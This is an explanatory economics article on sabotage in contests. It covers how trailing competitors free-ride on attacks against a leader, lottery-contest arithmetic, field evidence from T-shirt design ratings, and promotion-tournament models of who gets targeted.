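# Sabotage as a public good and free-riding among trailing competitors

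## What sabotage in a contest is, and why third parties gain from it

In economics, a contest is a competition in which participants spend resources they cannot recover in order to win a prize. Elections, lawsuits, patent races, promotions and wars are all contests. The side that loses a lawsuit, for example, still has to pay its lawyers. A participant can improve its odds by spending resources to raise its own performance, which economists call effort, or to lower a rival's, which they call sabotage. The saboteur gets the whole benefit when there are only two contestants, but when there are more, damaging one improves the chances of all the others, including those who did nothing. Each contestant therefore has a reason to leave the sabotage to someone else, and the leader may not be sabotaged at all, even though everyone behind would gain from it.

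### Effort and sabotage

*Sabotage in Contests* (Chowdhury and Gürtler, 2015), a survey of the economics of the subject, retells an example from the American cash register trade. In the 1890s John H. Patterson, who owned the National Cash Register Company, employed salesmen who did not sell anything. They followed rival firms' salesmen from shop to shop and talked customers into cancelling the orders they had just placed. If Patterson had paid the same wages to men who promoted his own machines, the spending would have counted as effort rather than sabotage.

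Sabotage in this sense is meant to improve the saboteur's chance at the prize. That motive separates it from spite and from punishment, which people often inflict without expecting material gain. Sabotage overlaps with cheating but isn't the same, since an athlete who takes a banned drug cheats but sabotages nobody. Sabotage takes effort to carry out and hide, and the saboteur risks a penalty if caught. Amegashie (2013) notes in *Sabotage in Contests* that economists have modelled the damage as a direct cut in the rival's output, a rise in the rival's cost of producing it, or a fall in the prize's value to the rival.

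The standard model puts these pieces together. Contestant *i* receives the loser's prize *w* in any event, and with probability *pᵢ* also receives the difference Δ*w* between winning and losing. After subtracting the cost *cᵢ* of effort and sabotage together, the expected payoff is

*w* + *pᵢ*Δ*w* − *cᵢ*.

A contestant who cares only about this number will sabotage until a little more sabotage would add as much to *cᵢ* as to *pᵢ*Δ*w*. This calculation includes the benefit to the saboteur's own chance of winning but not the effect on anyone else's.

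### Where the victim's lost chances go

If exactly one contestant wins, everyone's chances of winning must add up to one. Any chance the victim loses to sabotage therefore goes to the other contestants.

Suppose a prize is worth $100 million, so each percentage point of winning chance is worth $1 million to a risk-neutral contestant. Firms A and B each have a 50 percent chance of winning. B can spend $7 million on sabotage that lowers A's chance by ten percentage points. B gains all ten points, which are worth $10 million, so it goes ahead with the sabotage.

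With a third firm in the contest, suppose A has a 50 percent chance of winning, B and C have 25 percent each, and the same act against A still costs B $7 million. If A's lost chances pass to the others in proportion to the chances they already hold, A falls to 40 percent and B and C each rise to 30. B pays $7 million for a gain of $5 million, while C gains $5 million without paying anything. Together the two firms would come out $3 million ahead, but B would lose $2 million, so it leaves A alone.

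The same thing could have happened to Patterson. When one of his men persuaded a shopkeeper to cancel an order, the shopkeeper still had no cash register, and a third manufacturer could have made the sale. Effort does not benefit third parties in this way. If Patterson had built a better machine, he would have gained on all his rivals without sharing the gain.

This argument depends on two conditions. First, the sabotage must be directed, which is economists' term for sabotage that targets one rival rather than harming all rivals at once. If B's act harmed C as much as A, C would not gain from it. Second, somebody must win. Chowdhury and Gürtler point out that models of sabotage treat the total probability of winning as fixed, which need not hold in a patent race, for instance. If every entrant could fail, some of the victim's lost chances go to nobody, and both the saboteur and the bystanders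 gain less than the arithmetic above suggests.

### Public goods, free-riding and privileged groups

Damage to A is what economists call a public good for B and C. The classic treatment, Mancur Olson's *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965), defines a public good as one that nobody can feasibly withhold from the other members of a group once any member has it. The definition is relative to the group. Olson's example is a parade, which is a public good for people whose windows overlook the route and a private good for those who must buy a seat in the stands. For directed sabotage, the group is every contestant except the victim.

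Members of such a group all want the good, but each would prefer that the others do all the work of providing it, since each will usually benefit either way. Free-riding means acting on that preference by contributing little or nothing.

It was common before Olson to assume that people with a common interest would act on it. His reply was a piece of bookkeeping. Let *F* be the fraction of the group's total gain that goes to one member. That member will gain from providing the good alone if

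*F* > cost of the good ÷ gain to the whole group.

In the three-firm example, the right-hand side is 7/10. B's fraction is one half, so B does nothing. But suppose B is a strong runner-up, with A at 50 percent, B at 40 and C at 10. Under the same proportional rule, B collects eight of A's ten lost points and C collects two. B's fraction is 0.8, which exceeds 0.7, so B pays the $7 million and C gains $2 million without paying anything. Olson calls a group privileged when at least one member gains enough to supply the good even if it pays the full cost. He notes a "surprising tendency" in small groups for the small to exploit the great, because the member with the most at stake pays for a good the others also enjoy.

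Even a privileged group tends to get less of the good than would be best for it as a whole. Suppose B could sabotage A a second time, for another ten points, but A is now on its guard and the attempt would cost $9 million. The two trailing firms together would gain $10 million, but B would gain only $8 million of that, so it stops after one attempt. Olson's general condition is that a member stops buying when its own share of the extra gain no longer covers the extra cost, whereas the group would want to continue until the *entire* extra gain no longer covered it. The shortfall disappears only if members split the extra cost in the same proportions as the extra benefit. Here B would pay $7.2 million and C $1.8 million, and both would come out slightly ahead. But two firms competing for the same prize may be unable to strike and enforce such a bargain, especially over conduct that is very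 often illegal.

Olson calls a group intermediate when no member gains enough to act alone but the group is small enough that each member notices what the others do. He considers the outcome in such a group indeterminate. The equal firms B and C were in this position, since the sabotage would be profitable for both at $3.5 million each, but they might or might not manage to arrange it. In a very large group, where no single contribution makes a noticeable difference, Olson expects nothing to happen without coercion or a separate reward for those who take part.

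Olson also concedes that a privileged group can fail. If the first act against A had cost only $4 million, B and C, at 25 percent each, would each have had reason to pay for it alone, but each would have preferred that the other pay, so both might have waited. Olson doubts that such a mistake would last. That seems fair for a good that people can supply at any time, but less so for a contest that ends on a set date.

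Some of the trailing competitors could also form a coalition against the leader. They may gain even if only they carry out the sabotage, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Free Rider Problem* observes that such a subgroup has a collective action problem of its own. It also has only weak ways to discipline free riders. A party to a trade can call it off if the other tries to free-ride, but coalition members can punish outsiders only by not sabotaging the leader, which hurts the members too.

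### Three ways in which contributions combine

So far, B's sabotage has either happened or not. When several contestants sabotage the same victim, the result also depends on how their contributions combine. Hirshleifer (1985), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, uses the term "social composition function" for the rule that turns individual contributions *x*₁, *x*₂, … into the amount *X* that the whole group enjoys. Three such rules matter for sabotage.

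Under additive supply, *X* is the sum of the contributions. Repeated harassment is roughly additive, because if several competitors bring nuisance lawsuits against the leader, each suit uses up more of the leader's time and money, and it hardly matters who filed it.

Under best-shot supply, *X* equals the largest single contribution. If one strike destroys the leader's only factory, weaker strikes before it and any strikes after it add nothing to *X*.

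Under weakest-link supply, *X* equals the smallest contribution, *X* = min *xᵢ*. An embargo on a component that the leader cannot make itself works this way when any one supplier could meet the leader's whole demand. A single defector then defeats the embargo, and the suppliers who kept to it have given up their sales for nothing.

The temptation to free-ride differs considerably among these rules. Under the weakest-link rule, a contestant who holds back lowers the total to their own level and loses the benefit along with everyone else, whereas under the best-shot rule they lose nothing if someone else acts. Harrison and Hirshleifer (1989), in *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods*, therefore expected the least free-riding under the weakest-link rule and the most under the best-shot rule. Their laboratory experiments, in which subjects moved in sequence,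 strongly confirmed this. They studied public goods in general rather than sabotage, so the result is a guide to incentives but doesn't settle how rivals for a prize would behave.

More free-riding does not always make the leader safer. Under the best-shot rule, one willing attacker is enough to destroy the leader's factory, even if everyone else does nothing. Members of an embargo have little reason to shirk as long as they all expect the others to comply, but the leader can get around the embargo by paying one supplier enough to sell.

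Real cases often fall between the pure types. Cornes (2007) treats Hirshleifer's two rules as the ends of a range that also includes "weaker-link" and "better-shot" goods. An embargo with one small defector is a fair example of a weaker link, because the leader gets some of the components it wants but not all of them.

### A public good among rivals

Sabotage is an unusual public good, most obviously because it consists of harming somebody. But Olson noted that a public good for one group may be a "public bad" for another, as a tariff is for the people who buy the protected product.

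More oddly, the beneficiaries are competing with one another. Olson distinguished inclusive goods, such as a change in the law, whose benefits expand to cover newcomers, from exclusive goods, whose benefit is fixed in amount. His example of the latter is the higher price that firms in an industry obtain by restricting output, because whatever one firm sells at that price, another cannot. A sabotaged leader's lost chances are also an exclusive good. In the example above, there were ten points to share out, and any that went to C were unavailable to B.

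Lobbyists for a new law therefore welcome others who join them, whereas each trailing competitor would like fewer others to benefit from the sabotage. If B spends money on sabotage and C does not, C can also put the money it saved into its own effort, which hurts B's chances. Olson thought that exclusive groups usually need every member to participate, since one firm outside a price agreement can expand its output until it has taken all the gains, and that this invites each member to hold out for better terms. This applies only partly to sabotage, because a bystander with little chance of winning cannot capture much of what the leader loses, however long it holds out. A strong runner-up can therefore sometimes ignore such a bystander.

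When economists find that contestants sabotage "too little", they mean too little for the trailing competitors as a group. The victim would disagree, and in most contests so would the public. Chowdhury and Gürtler list the usual losses: sabotage uses up resources and destroys useful output, the prospect of it discourages people from working hard, and the most able may choose not to compete. Targets also spend money on defences. On this view, free-riding among saboteurs is a good thing, and their survey includes a larger field of contestants among the ways to restrict sabotage.

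Sabotage can benefit society when the effort it disrupts is wasteful. If employees compete for a promotion by flattering or bribing the boss, colleagues who obstruct them may help the firm. Similarly, a candidate who exposes an opponent's lies harms a rival but benefits voters. Whether society should want a particular leader brought down depends on what the leader would do with the prize, not on the logic of free-riding.

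*Sabotage in Rent-Seeking Contests* (Konrad, 2000) calls sabotage a "small number" phenomenon because others share the gain, which suggests that a leader with many pursuers is fairly safe from all of them. But Chowdhury and Gürtler report that saboteurs usually target their most able rival. The difference matters, for example, for Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), the idea that states will disable a rival's bid for dominance in artificial intelligence and that the expectation of this deters such bids. MAIM presupposes that at least one trailing state will carry out the sabotage even though the others share the benefit. When do trailing competitors act together against a leader, when does only one of them act, and when do they all mostly leave the leader alone?

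## A lobbying contest: why sabotage shrinks as the number of rivals grows

Konrad built his argument on lobbying. Several interest groups want the same favour from a government, such as a city's only casino licence, and each spends money to win over the officials who will decide. Economists call this rent-seeking because the groups spend resources to capture an existing gain rather than create a new one. A group can supply information that favours its own project. In a passage that Amegashie quotes, Konrad observes that it can also supply damaging information about a particular alternative or make a competing group's campaign less effective. If one casino company leaks a report on a rival's links to organised crime, every other applicant benefits too.

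Konrad calls this sharing of the gain the dispersion effect, and it grows stronger as the number of rivals rises. Amegashie credits him with discovering that nobody sabotages once there are enough contestants. The number needed depends on how performance translates into a chance of winning and how much sabotage costs.

### Scores as raffle tickets

The usual rule in this literature, which the economist Gordon Tullock introduced in 1980, gives each contestant a chance of winning equal to its share of everyone's combined performance. For two contestants who can also sabotage each other, Amegashie writes it as

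*p*₁ = *g*(*e*₁ − *s*₂) / [*g*(*e*₁ − *s*₂) + *g*(*e*₂ − *s*₁)],

where *e*₁ is contestant 1's effort, *s*₂ is the sabotage that contestant 2 directs at it, and *g* is an increasing function. He lists Konrad's model among those that take this approach. In the simplest version, the lottery contest, a contestant's score *y* is just its effort minus the damage that rivals have done to it. With any number of contestants, and *Y* for the sum of all their scores, contestant *i* wins with probability

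*pᵢ* = *yᵢ*/*Y*.

Each point of score works like a raffle ticket, so a contestant's chance of winning is its share of all the points. Effort adds to a contestant's own score, and sabotage lowers a rival's. Sabotaging one rival therefore raises the chances of every other contestant, including the saboteur, in proportion to the points each already holds.

A small addition to contestant *i*'s own score raises its chance of winning at a rate of (*Y* − *yᵢ*)/*Y*² per point. Destroying a small amount of a rival's score raises that chance at a rate of *yᵢ*/*Y*² per point. The ratio of the gain from sabotage to the gain from effort is *yᵢ*/(*Y* − *yᵢ*), which is contestant *i*'s odds of winning. For a contestant with an even chance, destroying a point helps as much as adding one, while for a contestant with a one-in-four chance, it helps a third as much.

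With *n* equal contestants, the ratio is 1/(*n* − 1). This is also the saboteur's share of what the victim loses, because the other *n* − 1 contestants split the loss equally. The table below assumes that every contestant has a score of 10 and gives the gains, in percentage points, from small changes.

| Number of contestants | Gain per point of a rival's score destroyed | Gain per point added to one's own score | Saboteur's share of the victim's loss |
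|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.5 | 2.5 | all of it |
| 3 | 1.1 | 2.2 | 1/2 |
| 5 | 0.4 | 1.6 | 1/4 |
| 10 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 1/9 |

Effort also loses some of its value when there are more rivals, because each point is a smaller share of the total. The dispersion effect accounts for the rest of the decline in sabotage, which appears as the widening gap between the two columns of gains.

### How many contestants are enough

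Suppose a lobby pays 1 for each point of effort and *c* for each point it destroys. Lobbies will go on adding effort until another point is worth exactly the 1 that it costs. With *n* equal lobbies, destroying a point is then worth 1/(*n* − 1), so a little sabotage pays only if *c* is smaller than that, or in other words if

*n* < 1 + 1/*c*.

If destroying a point costs a quarter as much as producing one, four lobbies will sabotage one another, five will be indifferent, and six will not do it. If destroying a point costs as much as producing one, there will be no sabotage among three or more lobbies.

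This condition does not depend on the size of the prize. A bigger prize makes each percentage point of winning chance more valuable, but it also makes every lobby work harder, so each point that sabotage destroys is a smaller share of the total. In the lottery contest, these two effects cancel. This result comes from treating sabotage as the removal of a fixed number of points. Chowdhury and Gürtler, however, report broad agreement, in theory and in experiments, that larger prizes bring more sabotage.

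Konrad also found that the possibility of sabotage can raise both lobbying effort and the dissipation rate, which is the fraction of the prize's value that the lobbies together spend. Without sabotage, *n* equal lobbies in a lottery contest spend (*n* − 1)/*n* of the prize's value, or half for two lobbies and nine tenths for ten.

Suppose three lobbies compete for a prize worth 90. Without sabotage, each buys 20 points, and together they spend 60. Now suppose each lobby can destroy up to two points of a rival's score at a cost of 0.4 per point. Since 0.4 is less than 1/2, all three do it. If each loses two points, each will buy 22 to be left with 20. Each still has a one in three chance of winning, but together they now spend 68.4, including the cost of the sabotage.

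If a fourth lobby enters, a destroyed point is worth only 1/3, which is less than 0.4, so the sabotage ends. The four lobbies spend 67.5 in total, slightly less than the three did. If sabotage had been impossible from the start, the fourth lobby would have raised total spending from 60 to 67.5. Amegashie reports Konrad's more general point that when contestants can sabotage one another, adding more of them does not necessarily increase total spending.

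This argument assumes that no lobby can do much damage. Riedl, Grad and Lettl (2024), in *Competition and Collaboration in Crowdsourcing Communities*, prove that in a lottery contest each further act of sabotage brings the saboteur more than the last, because the total score keeps shrinking. In their model, a contestant therefore sabotages either every rival of a given strength or none. This hardly matters for a lobby that can destroy at most a tenth of the total score, since the gain per point rises by at most a ninth. But a lobby that could easily eliminate all nine of its rivals would win for certain and share the gain with no one. A large field therefore protects its members much less against a lobby that can eliminate its rivals than against one that can do only limited damage.

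### Four unequal contestants

Contestants are seldom equal, and it matters who gains the most. Suppose four contestants have scores of 40, 30, 20 and 10 and compete for a prize worth 100, so each percentage point of winning chance is worth 1. The table shows how much each contestant gains from destroying 10 points of a rival's score and from adding 10 points to its own.

| Score | Chance of winning | Gain from destroying 10 of a rival's points | Gain from adding 10 points of its own |
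|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 40% | 4.4 | 5.5 |
| 30 | 30% | 3.3 | 6.4 |
| 20 | 20% | 2.2 | 7.3 |
| 10 | 10% | 1.1 | 8.2 |

If one of the trailing competitors cuts the leader's score by 10, the leader's chance of winning falls from 40 to 33.3 percent. The three trailing competitors gain 3.3, 2.2 and 1.1 percentage points, or 6.7 in total. If the sabotage costs the equivalent of 3 points, only the runner-up has a reason to act. Its net gain is about 0.3 points, while the two weaker contestants gain 3.3 between them without acting. In Olson's terms, the trailing competitors are a privileged group as long as the sabotage costs less than 3.3 points. At a cost of 5 points, none of them acts, although together they would gain 1.7 if one did.

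A model with a rather different setting suggests that when the runner-up commits sabotage, the weaker contestants often won't add any of their own. *Sabotage and Free Riding in Contests with a Group-Specific Public-Good/Bad Prize* (Baik and Lee, 2025) considers two regions that compete to host an airport. Some residents of each region would benefit from the airport and others would suffer from the noise, and residents can spend money to help their own region's bid or to sabotage it. Depending on how much the residents stand to gain or lose, either nobody commits sabotage or the person with the most to lose in each region does all of it.

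Only the resident with the most to lose contributes, because contributions add up and a unit costs everyone the same. That resident stops when one more unit of sabotage is no longer worth its cost, and by then it is worth even less to the neighbours. Baik and Lee's residents sabotage their own side rather than a rival for the prize, so their behaviour parallels Konrad's argument but doesn't test it. Still, the same logic would leave the whole burden with the runner-up if sabotage costs all the trailing competitors the same per unit. The weaker ones may have reason to join in if sabotage becomes more expensive the more of it one contestant does, or if the runner-up soon runs out of opportunities.

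When contestants are unequal, adding more of them reduces sabotage only if the newcomers have a real chance of winning. Suppose three contestants have 30 points each and a hundred more share the last 10. If one of the three sabotages another, it receives 30/70, or 43 percent, of what the victim loses. That is close to the half it would get in a three-way contest, and far more than the 1/102 that the formula 1/(*n* − 1) gives if *n* includes all 103 contestants.

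The lottery contest is also limited in what it can show about leaders, because the runner-up gains the same 3.3 points whether or not the leader is the victim. If the runner-up removes 10 tickets from the third-place contestant, or eliminates the last-place one, it still holds 30 of the remaining 90 tickets. The leader then gains 4.4 points as a bystander, but this doesn't matter to a runner-up that cares only about its own chance of winning.

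The leader also gains more from sabotage than anyone else. At a cost of 4, only the leader would sabotage. The lottery contest therefore explains how much sabotage to expect and who will do it, but not whom they will target, since nothing in it would lead the trailing competitors to single out the leader.

### Raising a rival's costs

Lobbies can also hurt a rival by making its work more expensive, for instance with disclosure requests that add legal fees to every meeting with an official. *Productive versus destructive efforts in contests* (Amegashie, 2012) models this kind of sabotage. In the model, identical contestants first spend money to raise one another's cost of effort, then compete in a lottery contest at the resulting costs. They do not sabotage at all while the prize is below a certain value. Above that value, effort stops growing and any further increase in the prize goes into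 sabotage. According to Chowdhury and Gürtler, the model has no explicit solution for an arbitrary number of contestants, but numerical simulations show no sabotage in large contests.

A contest between two rivals shows where the threshold comes from. Suppose a unit of effort initially costs 1, and each 1 that a contestant spends on sabotage raises its rival's unit cost by 1. If the prize is worth *V* and both contestants have unit cost *k*, each chooses effort *V*/(4*k*), and a little more sabotage gains the saboteur *V*/(4*k*) per 1 spent. At the initial cost of 1, sabotage is therefore worthwhile only when *V* is greater than 4. With a larger prize, both contestants sabotage until *k* reaches *V*/4, which brings effort back down to 1. Each then expects a profit of 1, whether the prize is worth 5 or 500, because spending on sabotage uses up the rest of the profit.

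With *n* equal contestants who all start at a unit cost of 1, the value of a small first act of sabotage against one rival is 2*V*(*n* − 1)/*n*³. The act is worthwhile only if the prize exceeds 4 for two contestants, 6.75 for three, about 16 for five and about 56 for ten. In the bigger fields, large-scale sabotage becomes worthwhile at somewhat smaller prizes than these, for much the same reason as before, but adding contestants still discourages sabotage, as in Konrad's model. Here, though, a large enough prize can offset a larger number of contestants, because raising a rival's unit cost does more damage the harder the rival tries, whereas destroying a fixed number of points does the same damage regardless of effort.

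A very large prize can bring sabotage back even when there are many rivals, if the available means of sabotage slow down everything a rival does. If they instead remove a fixed amount of the rival's work, raising the prize does nothing to overcome the dispersion effect.

### A contest with four hundred entries

Saboteurs usually hide what they do, so there is little field evidence on sabotage. The study by Riedl and colleagues is an exception because it uses confidential records of anonymous ratings. Threadless, an online company, held a weekly T-shirt design contest in which users scored entries from zero to five stars. Designers could rate their own entries and their competitors'. The average contest had 407 entries. If all entries were equally good, a designer who marked down a rival would gain 1/406 of whatever that rival lost.

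The gains from sabotage in such a field are tiny even for the best contestants. Riedl and colleagues give an example with a prize of $5,000, ten strong contestants, thirty weak ones and a hundred raters who have not entered. If an act of sabotage costs between 6 and 23 cents, only the strong contestants commit it, and they target one another. A cost that low isn't absurd here, since giving a rival zero stars takes one anonymous click and the main deterrent is presumably a bad conscience.

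The researchers examined 38 million ratings from ten years of contests. They compared the ratings each designer gave in weeks with and without an entry in the running, and the ratings each design received from competitors and from designers who were not competing. On average, competing made people 0.8 percentage points less likely to give somebody else's design zero stars. They showed no such restraint in promoting themselves. When designers rated their own work, they gave it five stars 97 percent of the time.

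The designers promoted themselves heavily but on average did not sabotage rivals, which is roughly what one would expect from the dispersion effect in a field of this size. The match is imperfect, because a contestant with almost nothing to gain from sabotage should rate rivals honestly, and these designers rated them more generously than that. Riedl and colleagues attribute the generosity to the norms of a friendly community. They also did not compare small contests with large ones. The more telling result is that sabotage did occur among the most skilled designers, who were more likely than others to give a rival zero stars when they were competing themselves. That fits the raffle arithmetic, in which the gain from sabotage is proportional to the saboteur's own chance of winning. It also confirms that a large field doesn't eliminate sabotage among the few contestants with a real chance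 of winning.

### Several prizes, broad damage, retaliation and unequal means

Threadless usually printed between three and six designs each week, whereas the lottery contest has a single winner. The dispersion effect still applies when the number of prizes is fixed, because any chance of winning that the victim loses goes to the other contestants, and the saboteur gets only part of it. But several prizes can redirect sabotage toward weaker opponents, according to *Selection Efficiency in Multiple-Prize Tournaments with Sabotage*. Chowdhury and Gürtler note that in the extreme case, where everyone except the worst performer wins a prize, contestants will prefer to sabotage the weak to make sure that somebody else comes last.

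The result depends much more on the assumption that sabotage is directed at a single rival. A lobby might instead persuade the government to bring forward the application deadline, which would damage every competing bid but not its own, which is already finished. If this cuts each rival's score by a tenth, it helps the saboteur as much as raising its own score by a ninth, however many rivals there are. No bystander shares the gain, so sabotage does not become less attractive relative to effort as the field grows. The one experiment on contest size that Chowdhury and Gürtler discuss used sabotage of this kind and found that size made no difference.

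Retaliation usually makes the free-rider problem worse, because bystanders share the gain from sabotage but the victim takes revenge only on the saboteur. In the four-contestant example, where the runner-up spends 3 on sabotage and gains 3.3, an expected loss of more than 0.3 from retaliation would be enough to deter it. Chowdhury and Gürtler report that subjects in laboratory experiments retaliate, and that the threat of retaliation deters sabotage. But victims can retaliate only if they know whom to blame, which is obvious with one rival but not with nine. A larger field therefore reduces the gain from covert sabotage and may also reduce its risk, and it's not clear in general which effect is larger.

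Finally, sabotage rarely costs every contestant the same. If the contestant with 20 points can damage the leader at a cost of 2 while the runner-up's cost would be 5, the weaker of the two will act, since it gains 2.2. A bigger field is more likely to include somebody with a low cost, but when the number of contestants with equal scores doubles, each one's gain from a given small act of sabotage falls to a quarter. If their costs are spread evenly between zero and some high figure, each is then a quarter as likely to find sabotage worthwhile. With twice as many contestants, the expected number of saboteurs therefore falls by half. The conclusion is different if some contestants can act at almost no cost, as the raters at Threadless could.

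Unequal means also help separate the dispersion effect from the temptation to wait for others. If only the runner-up could sabotage the leader, it would have nobody to wait for, but it would still refuse to pay 5 for a gain of only 3.3 points. Sabotage would be worthwhile for the runner-up only if someone else shared the cost.

The lottery rule is the assumption that matters most for the leader. It gives a contestant with a third of the total score a one-in-three chance of winning, which leaves a lot to luck. Beviá and Corchón (2024), in *Sabotage*, warn that contests in which winning depends more strongly on effort may give contestants a significant incentive to sabotage. Suppose the chances in the four-contestant example are proportional to the squares of the scores, so that the leader starts with 53 percent and the runner-up with 30. With equal contestants, a destroyed point would still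 be worth 1/(*n* − 1) as much as an added one, so the dispersion effect survives. But the runner-up is no longer indifferent among victims. Destroying 10 points raises its chances by 9.1 percentage points if they belong to the leader, 3.3 if they belong to the contestant in third place, and 1.0 if they belong to the one in last place. At a cost of 5, which kept every trailing competitor from acting in the lottery contest, the runner-up has good reason to attack the leader but still none to attack the other two.

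## A promotion tournament: why the leader still draws most of the sabotage

Squaring the scores in the lottery contest made the leader the best target. The leader is also the best target in most contests where the best performance wins and performance depends partly on luck. Economists usually illustrate such contests with a promotion at work, where colleagues can sabotage one another by withholding information or bullying. *Selection Tournaments, Sabotage, and Participation* (Münster, 2006) studies a promotion contest among three or more colleagues of unequal ability who know one another well.

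### Beating one rival is not enough

In the simplest version of Münster's model, contestant *i*'s output is

*qᵢ* = *xᵢ* − Σ*sⱼᵢ* + *εᵢ*,

where *xᵢ* is the contestant's own effort, *sⱼᵢ* is the sabotage that rival *j* directs at *i*, and *εᵢ* is luck. Everyone chooses effort and sabotage at the same time. The contestant with the highest output receives a prize *w*, and the others receive nothing.

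Suppose Carol is competing for promotion with Ann, the best of the three, and Bob. Given her own luck, Carol has a 40 percent chance of beating Ann and an 80 percent chance of beating Bob. She needs to beat both, so her chance of promotion is 40 percent of 80 percent, or 32 percent. Sabotage that raises her chance of beating Ann by ten points raises her chance of promotion to 40 percent. A ten-point gain against Bob raises it only to 36 percent, because she will often beat Bob and still lose to Ann.

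A unit of sabotage may not be worth the same number of points against both rivals, however. To deal with this, let *F*(*z*) be the probability that a rival's luck is below *z*, let *f* be the corresponding density, and let *y* be the amount by which Carol's expected output exceeds a given rival's. For a given value of her own luck *ε*, her chance of promotion is

*F*(*y*_Ann + *ε*) × *F*(*y*_Bob + *ε*).

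Since this is a product, the benefit of sabotage depends on the proportion by which it raises each factor. Destroying a small unit of a rival's output raises that rival's factor by the proportion *f*/*F*. Münster assumes that *F* is log-concave, so this proportion falls as *F*'s argument rises. The bell curve and most other distributions that economists use have this property. The proportional gain is therefore always larger against the stronger rival, even where the gain in percentage points is smaller.

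The formula becomes very simple if luck follows a Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve that Münster also uses as an illustration. If *β* measures how much luck varies, contestant *i* gains

*pᵢpⱼ*/*β*

in winning chance for each small unit of *j*'s output that it destroys. With Ann at 50 percent, Bob at 30 and Carol at 20, Carol gains five thirds as much from sabotaging Ann as from sabotaging Bob. In the extreme case that Chowdhury and Gürtler describe, Carol is certain that Ann will beat Bob, so she has no reason to sabotage Bob at all. The two weaker shots in a three-way duel aim at the best one for the same reason.

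### How far sabotage closes the gap

Münster's first result applies to any equilibrium, where no contestant can gain by changing only their own choices. If Ann's expected output after all sabotage is higher than Bob's, every other contestant either sabotages Ann more than Bob or sabotages neither. This holds even if each saboteur's attacks on a given rival have diminishing returns, as long as Ann and Bob are equally hard to sabotage.

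The other contestants' sabotage can narrow Ann's lead over Bob but cannot reverse it. Suppose Ann would be ahead of Bob if the two of them were the only saboteurs. The others then destroy at least as much of her output as of his, but her expected output remains at least as high as his. If they destroyed so much that Ann fell behind, they would do better to sabotage Bob instead.

A stronger result follows if we also assume that each unit of sabotage destroys the same amount of output, and that a saboteur's costs depend only on their total sabotage, regardless of how they divide it among rivals. Then, if every contestant sabotages every other, they all have exactly the same chance of winning. If Ann still had a better chance than Bob, Carol could shift a unit of sabotage from Bob to Ann. This would improve Carol's chances without raising her costs, so the original situation would not be an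 equilibrium.

The table below shows a case based on Münster's example. A contestant's cost is half the square of their effort plus half the square of their total sabotage. Bob and Carol are less able than Ann, so their costs are 1.5 times this amount. The prize is worth 4,050, and luck follows a Gumbel distribution with *β* = 25.

| | Ann | Bob | Carol |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effort | 36 | 24 | 24 |
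| Output that Ann destroys | – | 9 | 9 |
| Output that Bob destroys | 11 | – | 1 |
| Output that Carol destroys | 11 | 1 | – |
| Expected output | 14 | 14 | 14 |

Bob and Carol aim eleven twelfths of their sabotage at Ann, and each of the three wins a third of the time. If sabotage were impossible, Ann would win 54 percent of the time.

Ann is worse off than her less able rivals. She has the same chance of promotion as they do, but her effort and sabotage cost her 810, while theirs cost 540 each. Her expected gain is therefore 540, compared with 810 for Bob and Carol. If all three could earn 600 elsewhere, only Ann would stay out, and the firm would certainly promote someone less able. Münster shows that ability lowers a contestant's payoff unless the cost of effort rises very steeply. Chowdhury and Gürtler report that in contests with several rounds, contestants may also work less in the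 early rounds to avoid becoming the leader whom everyone sabotages later.

Münster suggests that this may explain why some psychologists have found bullied employees to be more conscientious than their colleagues. His model can also accommodate studies that find victims to be less assertive. If a unit of sabotage does more damage to some contestants than to others, the more vulnerable contestants are less likely to win. If luck follows a Gumbel distribution, a contestant who suffers twice as much damage per unit as two otherwise identical rivals wins 20 percent of the time, while the rivals win 40 percent each.

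All of this requires the contestants to know who is ahead. If a firm keeps them in separate departments, they are less likely to know whom to sabotage.

### When the leader is too far ahead

Contestants can have equal chances only if they are not too different. In Münster's example, effort and sabotage cost weak contestants *γ* times as much as strong ones. Equal chances are possible for *γ* up to 1.6 with one strong contestant and two weak ones, and up to 2.5 with two strong and one weak.

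Beyond the limit, Bob and Carol direct all their sabotage at Ann and none at each other. They would shift even more to her if they could. If their costs are twice Ann's and everything else stays the same, Ann is still the favourite, but she wins 47 percent of the time, compared with 59 percent without sabotage.

When two contestants are strong and one is very weak, nobody sabotages the weak one. A lone leader such as Ann still sabotages weak contestants because they are her only rivals.

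### When one attack makes the next less worthwhile

In Münster's model, Carol's sabotage does the same damage to Ann's output whether or not Bob has also attacked Ann. *Sabotage in Promotion Tournaments* (Chen, 2003) instead adds together the sabotage by all of Ann's rivals, weighted by how good each of them is at it, and assumes that each addition to this total does less damage than the one before. For example, if Bob has already spread a damaging story about Ann, a second story from Carol may do little more harm.

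Chen also finds that more able contestants face more attacks, and that the most able may not have the best chance of promotion. But according to Münster, the contestant with the highest expected output in Chen's model does not necessarily face the most sabotage. Contestants in that model attract more attacks the better they are at productive work relative to sabotage. If everyone is equally good at sabotage, the most productive contestant faces the most sabotage in both models.

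The difference between the models greatly affects free-riding. Suppose the promotion is worth $1 million and the winning chances are again 50 percent for Ann, 30 for Bob and 20 for Carol. Luck follows a Gumbel distribution with *β* = 100, and a first act of sabotage destroys 10 units of the victim's output. A second act against the same victim destroys another 10 units under Münster's assumption but, in this example, only 4.1 under Chen's, as it would if damage grew with the square root of total sabotage. The table shows what each trailing contestant gains from sabotaging Ann.

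| | If nobody else has attacked Ann | If the other has, with constant damage | If the other has, with diminishing damage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bob's gain | $15,000 | $14,900 | $6,200 |
| Carol's gain | $10,000 | $9,900 | $4,100 |

Suppose an act of sabotage costs $8,000. If a second attack on Ann does as much damage as the first, Bob and Carol both attack her. Each benefits from the other's attack, but neither has a reason to wait for it. If the second attack does less damage, either of them would attack Ann alone, but neither would attack after the other had, so each has a reason to wait for the other to do it.

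Diminishing damage can also protect the leader by making someone else a better target. Once Bob has attacked Ann, Carol would gain about $6,500 from a first act against Bob. If sabotage cost $5,000, she would attack him rather than Ann, even though Ann is still the favourite.

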